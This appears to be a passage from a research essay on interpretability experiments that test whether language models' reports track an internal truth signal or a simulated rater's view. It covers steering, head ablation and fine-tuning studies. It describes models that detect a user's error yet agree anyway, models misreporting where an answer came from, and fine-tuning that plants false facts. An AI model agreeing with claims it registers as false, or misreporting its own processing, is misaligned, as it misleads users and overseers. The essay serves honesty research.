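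The simplest intervention changes a model's judgment of a short statement. *MURANO* (2026), a paper on software for interpretability experiments, reproduced an earlier study by Marks and Tegmark on Llama 2 13B. The researchers computed a truth direction from statements about cities, in the same way as Du and colleagues, then added it while the model read false statements. This closed 88% of the gap between the model's usual verdicts on false and true statements. Subtracting the direction while the model read true statements closed 98% of the gap.

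The intervention changed the model's verdict without changing the words of the statement, so the signal affects what the model reports. But a rater would know whether a city is in the country named, so the intervention may have changed the model's own view, its representation of an informed person's view, or both.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ran a similar experiment on sycophancy, looking for attention heads whose output differed both between true and false statements and between correct and incorrect user opinions. Turning off the heads that met both conditions in Gemma 2 2B raised the model's agreement with false opinions from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

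This experiment comes closest to measuring the truth effect in a sycophantic model. With the user's words unchanged, removing an internal signal that the claim was wrong made the model more likely to accept it. The signal had evidently been helping the model resist the user, which would be surprising if the report head ignored the truth. But the questions were trivia with known answers, so a simulator of an informed rater would also need a signal that the user was wrong, and removing it would have the same effect.

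Pandey concludes that models detect the error and agree anyway. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that an opinion can redirect retrieval before the model has picked an answer, because a model could detect that the user's claim is wrong without retrieving the correct answer. Turning off the attention heads that carry the opinion reduced sycophancy, while turning off the heads Pandey identified increased it.

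In larger models, other components can compensate when the shared heads are turned off. That test was no longer informative at 70 billion parameters, so Pandey instead removed a direction that separates wrong opinions from correct ones. This raised sycophancy by 27 percentage points in Llama 3.3 70B, from a baseline of 3.5%, and by 10.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B, from a baseline of 39%. Llama 3.3's later post-training had greatly reduced agreement with false opinions but left most of the shared heads in place.

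*Context or Knowledge* (2026) holds the visible evidence fixed more convincingly. Two models answered a question after receiving a document, then reported whether the answer had come from the document or from their own knowledge. The researchers changed an internal signal associated with the answer's source only after the model had written the answer. When the document was irrelevant, adding enough of the signal made both models attribute their answer to the document in every trial. When the document contained a false claim, subtracting the signal made them say they had relied on their own knowledge.

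A rater reading the irrelevant document could see that the answer wasn't there, yet the altered models said it was. Their reports followed an internal signal rather than the visible text, as a direct translator's would. But the question was about the model's own processing, and a head might translate on this topic while simulating a rater on others. The researchers also do not claim to have isolated a signal that represented only whether the model had used the document. Their change may have affected how the model represented the document's relevance, which is part of the rater's evidence.

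Finding a truth signal that works across topics may be difficult. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth, such as definitions and empirical facts, were barely better than chance at detecting sycophantic answers. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well, but adding its general direction to the activations made the models' answers slightly worse, while adding directions specific to one kind of truth improved them. A researcher who used only the general direction might therefore find no useful effect and wrongly conclude that the report head does not use information about the truth.

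The same intervention can also have different effects at different points in a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a direction that made a model more likely to answer "yes" in a simple prompt but could have the opposite effect in the middle of a longer exchange. Researchers can therefore rely on the sign of a measured truth effect only if they have checked the direction in the context where the test takes place.

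To hold the rater's view fixed, a researcher would also need to find where the model represents it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how a model tracks the beliefs of fictional characters. The model matches the character and object in a question to those in a story, then retrieves the state the character believes the object is in. If a model used a similar mechanism for its raters, a researcher might be able to change how it represents one rater's belief without changing the model's own view.

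Fine-tuning is another way to change what a model treats as true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained models to act on any fact placed in a special tag. On simple questions about facts that were not in the training data, the share of responses that treated the fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% to 86%. But a rater who reads the prompt can see the tag too, so the rater's evidence changes along with the model's belief. Fine-tuning on documents about a single false fact leaves the prompt unchanged, but if those documents are news articles and textbooks that assert the claim, the model also learns from them that people believe it.

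The contrastive method that Højmark and colleagues used for a grader's preferences could separate these two lessons. Researchers could write documents about an invented event, with two versions of what happened and two versions of what the public believes happened, and fine-tune a copy of a model on each of the four combinations. All four copies would then answer the same question about the event. A direct translator's answers would follow what the documents say happened, while a human simulator's would follow what the documents say the public believes.
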